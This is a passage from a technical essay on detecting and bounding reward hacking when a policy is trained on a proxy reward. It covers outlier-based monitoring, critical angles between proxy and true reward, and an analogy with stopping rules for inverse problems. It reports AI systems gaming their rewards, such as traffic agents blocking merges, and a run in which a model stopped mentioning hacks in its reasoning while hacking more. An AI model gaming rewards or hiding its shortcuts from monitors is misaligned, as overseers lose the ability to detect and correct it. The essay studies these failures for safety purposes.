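Sampling noise limits how low the second threshold can be. Suppose a designer samples 200 responses at each check and stops training if six or more are outliers. If the true outlier share is 1%, each check has about a 1.6% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one over 50 independent checks is more than half. If a new failure then makes another 2% of responses outliers, the rule has only slightly better than an even chance of detecting it at a given check. Larger samples help, and nobody has to rate them. But the designer still has to decide whether a failure in 2% of responses outweighs improvements in the rest, which depends on the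 true reward.

The evidence that the overall pattern transfers is fairly good, since hacked responses were outliers for all four language models and on 15 datasets. However, the models were of similar size, and each comparison used an InfoRM model and reference responses made for that language model. Miao and colleagues do not report setting a stopping threshold on some models and testing it on another, which is the experiment that would show whether a designer could do without new labels.

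In InfoRM, β controls the strength of compression. When β was below 0.1, the outlier share rose sharply late in training, and at 0.1 and above it stayed low. The outlier share therefore ruled out weak compression, but it could not identify the best of the stronger settings, because too much compression also removes useful information. The choice of 0.1 was based on win rates judged by GPT-4.

### When the fall is sudden

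In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents on flawed proxies in four simulated environments, including traffic control and insulin dosing. They varied the agents' abilities through changes such as larger networks or longer training. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some cases the true reward dropped sharply once ability passed a certain level, because the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. In the traffic environment, for instance, larger networks learned to stop cars from merging, as in the earlier highway example.

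The sharp rise in the outlier share is later evidence of sudden change, here within a single run. Miao and colleagues note that the rise coincides with the appearance of outliers, which is expected because the measure counts outliers. A designer would need to know whether the rise comes before or after quality falls, but Miao and colleagues don't report the time between the two.

A late alarm may do little harm if the designer can return to a version saved before the policy got worse. Suppose a run saves its policy every 100 steps, and the true return collapses between steps 400 and 420. If the outlier share jumps at the step 500 check, the designer can restore the version from step 400 and lose only 100 steps of computation. A sudden collapse may even be easier to detect than a slow decline, which could stay below the threshold for a long time. But restoring an earlier version cannot undo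 what the policy has already done in the real world, such as controlling traffic.

Sudden changes are a greater problem for thresholds carried over from smaller models. If a small model never discovers a certain exploit, its runs can't be used to test whether the signal would respond to it. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, much as the outlier share compares responses with the reference policy's. The best comparison method differed between tasks, so success on one task did not show which detector to use on the next.

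### When training acts on the signal

Training can also change a warning sign so that it stops working. Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, and this text sometimes mentions that the model is taking a shortcut. Counting such mentions is another way to monitor training without true labels.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run in which the reward depended partly on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Over the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone watching only the terms in the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

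Suppose there were 1,000 hacks at the start and their number grew by the same 26%. Hacks mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen by about 10%, from 888 to about 801, while silent hacks rose from 112 to about 459. A monitor that counted only the mentioned hacks would have shown an improvement even though total hacking had increased.

This small run did not contribute to any production model, and its figures may not carry over to larger runs. But in a comparable Google run where the reasoning no longer affected the reward, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so training on the reasoning is a likely cause of the drop. Discovering the problem required examining the solutions as well as the reasoning.

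The outlier share carries the same risk when it becomes part of the reward. Miao and colleagues' penalty trains the policy to keep its Mahalanobis distance low, and they cite the low outlier share as further evidence that the penalty prevents overoptimisation. That training would produce a low share whether or not the responses were good. GPT-4's judgements are better evidence because the policy was not trained on them. On Anthropic-Harmless, GPT-4 preferred the penalised Llama 2 model to the unpenalised one in 39.2% of comparisons and the reverse in 16.3%, with the rest tied.

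In the early-stopping experiment, by contrast, the policy learned from a standard reward model, and InfoRM only monitored it. Training therefore did not directly optimise the outlier share. Designers could still optimise it indirectly by repeating a run with different settings until the share stays low, and they may then select a run whose failures the measure misses.

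## Can the bound be known with no ground truth at all?

Designers with no true labels still have the proxy, the environment and every policy that training produces. But once they have chosen the proxy, nothing in training depends on the true reward, so they can't learn from the run how far apart the two are. A bound has to come from how the proxy was made or from an assumption about the true reward.

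### Two true rewards, one training run

In the three-action example, the proxy rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2. Two possible sets of true rewards, (0, 2, 1.5) and (0.5, 0, 2), are both 43.9° from this proxy. After training reaches the edge between B and C, it moves along that edge to C. During this move, the true return falls from 1.667 to 1.5 with the first set and rises from 1.333 to 2 with the second.

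Training uses only the proxy, so the policies and proxy scores are identical in both cases. A rule that uses only these must therefore stop at the same point in both. Stopping at the edge is right under the first true reward but loses 0.667 under the second, where the rule should continue to C. Continuing to C would lose 0.167 under the first.

After projection, the two rewards have the same component along the proxy and equal and opposite components perpendicular to it. The record doesn't even determine the angle between the proxy and the true reward, since the run would have been the same if the two were identical.

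More detailed monitoring has the same limit, because the share of outlying responses and the disagreement between reward models would also be identical in both cases. These measures are useful only if something connects them to the true reward, as GPT-4's labels did in Miao and colleagues' experiments.

### What is safe without a bound

Under Theorem 1, a step is safe if the proxy it gains per unit of distance is at least sin θ times the maximum. If θ could be anything below 90°, sin θ could be arbitrarily close to 1, so only a step that gains the full maximum is safe. Steepest ascent gains the maximum only until its first bend, so training can't safely go past that point.

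If the angle is 90°, the first stretch leaves the true return unchanged, and if it is larger, the true return falls from the first step. So even this most cautious rule depends on knowing that the proxy points in roughly the right direction.

Karwowski and colleagues overlook this in their proposal for improving the proxy during training, which begins with a randomly drawn reward and a bound of 90°. If a reward and its negative are equally likely to be drawn, the bound is wrong half the time, and when it is wrong, the first stretch of training lowers the true return. The algorithm should get a better proxy before it starts optimising.

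Stopping at the first bend also guarantees only a very small improvement. In the example, where the angle is 43.9°, the true return rises by 0.5 on the first stretch. It would rise by only 0.012 if the angle were 89° and the true reward had the same projected length.

The amount of training this rule allows depends on the starting policy. With many actions, evenly spaced proxy scores and equal starting probabilities, the first bend comes after about a third of the possible proxy gain. But if the starting policy in the three-action example picked A once in 1,000 times, the path would reach the edge after moving 0.1% of the probability. A trained language model gives most possible answers far less probability than that, so the rule would stop almost immediately.

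### What can comparisons and demonstrations establish?

A proxy learned from human data does carry information about the true reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what even unlimited data of this kind would leave undetermined. Several rewards may fit the data equally well, which is harmless for a given purpose if they all lead to the same result.

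In the most favourable case, a labeller compares whole runs of behaviour and chooses the better one with odds of exp(β × the difference in return). We can then infer the size of each difference from how often the labeller chooses the worse run. With unlimited comparisons and a known β, the fitted reward could differ from the true one only in ways that don't affect how it ranks policies, so the projected angle between them would be zero.

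A labeller who never made mistakes would reveal less, because the comparisons would show only the order. In the three-action example, the order A, B, C fits any reward that puts B between the other two. All such rewards are within 30° of the proxy, which is just close enough to make training all the way to C safe. But the order isn't enough when outcomes are uncertain. With rewards of 0, 0.1 and 2, a coin flip between A and C is better than B, while with rewards of 0, 1.9 and 2 it is worse.

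Expert demonstrations leave more of the reward undetermined. If the expert always picks B, we learn that B is best but not how A compares with C. This doesn't matter if training continues to the optimum, because every reward that fits the demonstrations leads to B, but it can matter if training stops early. Suppose the proxy rewards for A, B and C are 1.5, 2 and 0, and the true rewards are 0, 2 and 1.5. Training to the end reaches the best policy, with a true return of 2, but stopping at the first bend gives a true return of 1.143, slightly below the starting value of 1.167. Skalse and colleagues note that it may be wise to preserve the ranking of all policies, because practical algorithms may not find the optimum. The same reasoning applies when training is stopped early on purpose.

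A bound can also fail when the environment changes. Suppose an action in a simulator leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability. Demonstrations can't distinguish a reward of 0 for both outcomes from rewards of 1,000 and −1,000, because both average zero. If the first outcome has a 60% chance in the real world, the rewards of 1,000 and −1,000 average 200 there, while the zero rewards still average 0. The projected angle also depends only on averages, so the angle between two rewards can be 0° in the simulator and large outside it. Comparing the rewards for individual outcomes would reveal the difference.

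These results assume that people choose in exactly the way the learning algorithm supposes, which Skalse and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

### Telling preferences from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They explain a person's behaviour by a reward and a *planner*, the process that turns the reward into choices. With no restriction on the planner, any reward fits any behaviour. A person who always picks B might want B and choose well, want to avoid B and choose as badly as possible, or want nothing in particular and pick B out of habit.

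Preferring the simplest explanation of behaviour doesn't identify the true reward, because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the description's length. The original and reversed rewards are 180° apart, so behaviour alone can't establish even that a proxy is within 90° of the true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is more complex than some absurd ones, though they leave this as a conjecture.

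If nothing is known about the reward, no policy can guarantee regret below half the largest possible value, as Everitt and colleagues proved. With three actions and rewards between −1 and 1, the policy with the lowest worst-case regret picks each action a third of the time, and its regret can still reach 1.33 out of a maximum of 2.

Nobody believes that people choose as badly as they can, but we rule it out by making what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, a belief about what people want or how they reason that observation alone can't supply. More realistic cases are harder to settle. If labellers keep choosing longer answers, they may value the extra detail or mistake length for quality. Their comparisons would be the same either way, but rewarding length is a flaw in the proxy only if they are mistaken.

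### A few critical angles

A designer who is willing to make assumptions doesn't need to know the exact angle between the proxy and the true reward. A stretch of the path at an angle α to the proxy is safe as long as the true reward is within 90° − α of the proxy. This limit is the stretch's *critical angle*. The path has finitely many stretches because the polytope has finitely many faces. Under steepest ascent, their critical angles never increase along the path.

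In the earlier example with four actions and proxy rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, there are three stretches:

| Stretch | Share of the maximum proxy gain per unit of distance | Critical angle |
|---|---|---|
| Start to first bend | 100% | 90° |
| First bend to second bend | 63% | 39.2° |
| Second bend to the end | 32% | 18.4° |

A bound of 40° has the same effect as one of 89°, because both stop training at the first bend. So the designer only has to place the true angle in one of a few ranges. With three actions, there is one threshold after the first stretch, at 30°, and the designer has to decide whether the true angle is above or below it.

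Karwowski and colleagues plot these thresholds for an environment with three states, two actions and five proxies. Training ran to the end for the two proxies closest to the true reward, but for the two furthest away it stopped as soon as it crossed the critical angle.

Some thresholds are too small to be useful. If the proxy rewards were 0, 1.99 and 2, the critical angle for the edge between B and C would be about 0.25°. Such a tight bound would be hard to justify, but there would also be little reason to continue, since the remaining proxy gain is only 0.005.

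The angle condition is also stricter than necessary. With true rewards of 0.5, 0 and 2, the angle exceeds the 30° threshold, but moving along the edge to C is still safe because C is better than B. Any convincing reason to believe that C is at least as good as B would justify the move, even if the angle remained unknown.

### Assuming that the relevant features are known

One possible reason comes from the structure of the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* has a linear version of its max-min method for true rewards that are weighted sums of known features. This version treats the weights as unknown but non-negative, and looks for the worst case only among rewards of this form. A task with a million possible answers and five features then has five unknown weights instead of a million unknown rewards.

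Suppose A is a long answer that misses the question, B is a short answer that addresses it, and C is a long answer that addresses it and cites sources. The features are:

- addressing the question, worth 0, 1 and 1 for A, B and C
- citing sources, worth 0, 0 and 1.

Adding these gives the proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Any other non-negative weights still put C at or above B, and B at or above A. This shows, without anyone rating an answer, that the true reward is within 30° of the proxy and that training to C is safe.

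Now suppose people also value brevity, which is worth 0, 1 and 0. With a weight of 1.5 on addressing the question, 0 on sources and 0.5 on brevity, the true rewards are 0, 2 and 1.5. These are 43.9° from the proxy, so the 30° bound is wrong and training to C lowers the true return. You could not tell from the run that a feature was missing.

The result here depends entirely on the assumption that the weights are non-negative. If they could be negative, the two original features could produce any ranking of the three actions. The published method starts from this assumption but imposes a slightly different one. It first transforms the features to make them uncorrelated, then requires the new weights to be non-negative. When the original features are correlated, this can admit rewards with negative original weights or exclude some with positive ones.

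*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* tested the linear version in the traffic and pandemic simulations, where the true reward included a feature missing from the proxy. The missing feature was journey time in traffic and political cost in the pandemic, where it had as much weight as infections. When the worst case could use the true reward's features, the linear version's worst-case result declined, while the general method's hardly changed. The linear version still earned more true reward, at −675 against −750 in traffic and −9.9 against −11.0 in the pandemic. A missing feature invalidates the guarantee, but the policy may still perform well.

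The same paper acknowledges that it has no principled way to choose the correlation r without true labels. It suggests, but does not test, choosing the policy that minimises the largest shortfall over all possible values of r. The shortfall is how far the policy's guarantee falls below the best guarantee achievable if r were known.

In the three-action example, if r could be anything from 0 to 1, this method would pick B 21% of the time and C 79%. The true return would be 1.61 with true rewards of 0, 2 and 1.5, and 1.58 with true rewards of 0.5, 0 and 2. Stopping at the edge would give 1.67 and 1.33 respectively. The method needs no bound, but it no longer guarantees that the true return won't fall.

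### A similar theorem about noisy measurements

Mathematicians face a related problem when they reconstruct something from indirect measurements, such as an image from a scan. In an *ill-posed* inverse problem, small measurement errors can cause large errors in the reconstruction. A common approach adjusts the reconstruction step by step to fit the data. Early steps mostly recover real structure, while later ones increasingly fit the noise, so stopping in time is important.

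If the size of the noise is known to be at most δ, the *discrepancy principle* gives a stopping point:

stop when the mismatch with the data ≤ τδ,

where τ is a constant, usually a little above 1. As *Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2020) explains, even the exact solution can have a mismatch of δ, so there is no reason to fit the data more closely than that. Like the angle rule, this converts an assumed limit on the error into a stopping point.

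In 1985, Bakushinskii proved that a rule that uses the data but not the noise level δ can't work in the worst case. More precisely, if such a rule gives a reconstruction that approaches the truth as the noise shrinks to zero, whatever form the noise takes, then the problem is not ill-posed.

The proof relies on the same data having two possible explanations. Suppose the measurement shrinks some fine detail by a factor of 1,000. A reading of 0.001 could come from a detail of size 1 measured perfectly, or from no detail and an error of 0.001. The rule has to reconstruct the detail in case the data are perfect, but it also has to return something close to no detail in case the reading is a small error. An ill-posed problem has ever finer details that the measurement shrinks ever more, so no rule can do both.

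Rules that ignore the noise level often work anyway. One compares the reconstruction after k steps with the one after 2k steps, and picks the k for which they differ least. *A numerical comparison of some heuristic stopping rules for nonlinear Landweber iteration* (Hubmer, Sherina and colleagues, 2022) explains that such rules provably converge for linear problems if the noise contains enough irregular, fine-grained variation to be distinguishable from a smooth signal. Random measurement errors usually meet this condition. The condition can fail when the measurement does little smoothing, because the exact data may then look as irregular as the noise.

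Other kinds of knowledge can replace the noise level. According to *Regularization of statistical inverse problems and the Bakushinskii veto* (2010), one older method needs only an upper limit on the size of the solution. This resembles assuming that the true reward is built from known features, since both restrict the solution instead of the error. *Beyond the Bakushinskii veto* (2018) shows that repeated measurements are also enough to reconstruct the truth with high probability, using their average and a noise level estimated from how much they vary.

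With proxy rewards, too, the same record can fit two different true rewards that call for different stopping points, so a guarantee requires outside knowledge. Like a rule that ignores the noise level, the outlier share works under an assumption, in this case that bad responses look different from good ones. But there appears to be no theorem for reward models that provides a counterpart to the condition on noise.

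The two problems differ in other respects. Bakushinskii's theorem concerns what happens as the noise shrinks to zero in problems with infinitely many dimensions, and it doesn't rule out successful rules for finite ones. The argument about mirror-image rewards applies even with only three actions and a proxy that never improves. The data in an inverse problem are also measurements of the truth, so a solution's mismatch with them is informative at every step, whereas a training run only measures the proxy.

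Proxy errors are also less likely to behave like random noise. Averaging many measurements removes independent errors, but if the people comparing answers share a bias towards long ones, collecting more of their comparisons would only make the reward model overrate long answers more consistently.
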